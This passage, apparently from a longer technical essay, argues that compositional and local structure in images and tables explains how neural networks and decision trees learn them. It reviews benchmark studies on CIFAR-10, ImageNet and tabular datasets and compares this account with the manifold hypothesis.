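If an image's label is a composition of functions of small patches, networks with local connections should learn it from less data than fully connected networks. In 2015 Zhouhan Lin, Roland Memisevic and Kishore Konda trained a fully connected network to 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by adding slightly deformed copies of the training images. This was about ten percentage points below a decent convolutional network.

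In 2020 Behnam Neyshabur raised the accuracy of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 to 85% with a variant of the Lasso that removes small weights during training. The remaining connections were mostly local, although the method doesn't use the positions of pixels. This is some of the most direct evidence that useful features of images depend on a few nearby inputs.

More data can replace this built-in structure. In 2023 Gregor Bachmann and colleagues first trained fully connected networks on millions of other images, then reached more than 90% accuracy with them on CIFAR-10.

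Locality is weaker than composition, however. A sum of separate functions, one for each patch, is local but has no hierarchy above the patches. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge tested how well such a sum can classify images. Their network scores each 33 × 33 pixel patch separately and averages the scores. On ImageNet, its top five predictions included the correct class 87.6% of the time, compared with about 93% for a similar network that processes the whole image together. Much of the task therefore doesn't require combining distant parts of the image, although each patch still contains 3,267 numbers and the network uses many layers to process it.

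### Trees and networks on tables

The columns of a table, such as age, income and postcode, have no natural order, so a model can't exploit locality. The usual benchmark is gradient boosting, which adds up hundreds of small decision trees. Each leaf of a tree with depth k depends on at most k columns, where k is typically around six, so the model is a sum of functions with at most k inputs each. This is the additive structure over small groups of variables described in the earlier sections, without further composition.

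In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared tree-based models and neural networks on 45 datasets, mostly with about 10,000 training examples. Trees predicted better, even after extensive tuning of the networks. Adding irrelevant columns hurt ordinary fully connected networks more than trees. When the researchers rotated the data at random, replacing every column with a mixture of all columns, trees fell behind the networks. Trees therefore exploit structure that the rotation removes, such as irrelevant columns and effects that involve only a few columns at a time.

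Later comparisons are more favourable to networks. In 2023 Duncan McElfresh and colleagues found on 176 datasets that the difference between networks and trees was often negligible or smaller than the effect of lightly tuning the trees. TabPFN, a transformer that Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, beat tuned tree methods on datasets with up to 10,000 rows. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets from the same year, such pretrained models excelled on small datasets. Ordinary networks caught up with boosted trees when given enough time and combined into ensembles, though the trees remained strong.

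TabPFN learned to make predictions by training on millions of artificial tables. The program that generated them draws a random graph and computes each variable from the few variables that point to it, so the columns are sparse compositions. TabPFN's success on real tables suggests that sparse compositions describe those tables well too. But the artificial tables also imitate other properties of real data, such as categories and outliers, and nobody has isolated how much the compositions contribute.

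### The rival explanation: a low-dimensional surface

According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data lie near a surface whose dimension is much smaller than the number of variables, d. If so, the surface's dimension replaces d in the minimax rate, and learning can be feasible even if the target function is not compositional.

In 2021 Phillip Pope and colleagues estimated this dimension for several image collections from the distances between neighbouring images. On a surface of dimension D, the number of images within distance r grows as r^D. They checked the method on artificial images whose dimension they controlled. The last column of the table uses the highest estimate and assumes smoothness α = 2.

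| Images | Numbers per image | Estimated dimension | Data for half the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 19 times as much |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 180 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 3,400 times |

These dimensions are far smaller than the number of pixels, but the rate for ImageNet is still very slow. On a surface of dimension 43, the function would need smoothness 43 to match the smooth binary tree's factor of 2.8.

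The estimates are also fragile because they depend on small differences in distance. In 43 dimensions, an image's twentieth-nearest neighbour is only about 7% farther away than its nearest one. Such methods tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high.

Data can be both compositional and low-dimensional, and several observations fit both explanations. Networks more easily learn image datasets with a lower estimated dimension, as the manifold hypothesis predicts, but a simpler hierarchy could also lower the images' dimension. The data's dimension shrinks in the later layers of trained networks. This also happens in networks trained on the random hierarchy model, because they map synonyms to the same values.

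Deep networks can learn the random hierarchy model even when its data don't lie on a low-dimensional surface. For some choices of its parameters, the model produces every possible sequence, every input matters, and changing a single input can change the class. This result doesn't show that photographs have the same properties.

For real images, Cagnetta and colleagues point out that standard kernel methods can exploit a low-dimensional surface and smoothness, yet deep networks do much better on many benchmarks. Another argument comes from shuffling the pixels of all images in the same way, which leaves every distance between images unchanged, and therefore also the estimated dimension and the smoothness of the function. A fully connected network does equally well on shuffled images, but a convolutional network loses the neighbourhoods that its local connections rely on. The advantage of local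 connections therefore can't come from low dimension alone.

Rotating tabular data also preserves all distances, so a low-dimensional surface can't explain why trees lose their lead after the rotation. A sum of functions that each depend on only a few columns can explain it, with or without deeper composition.
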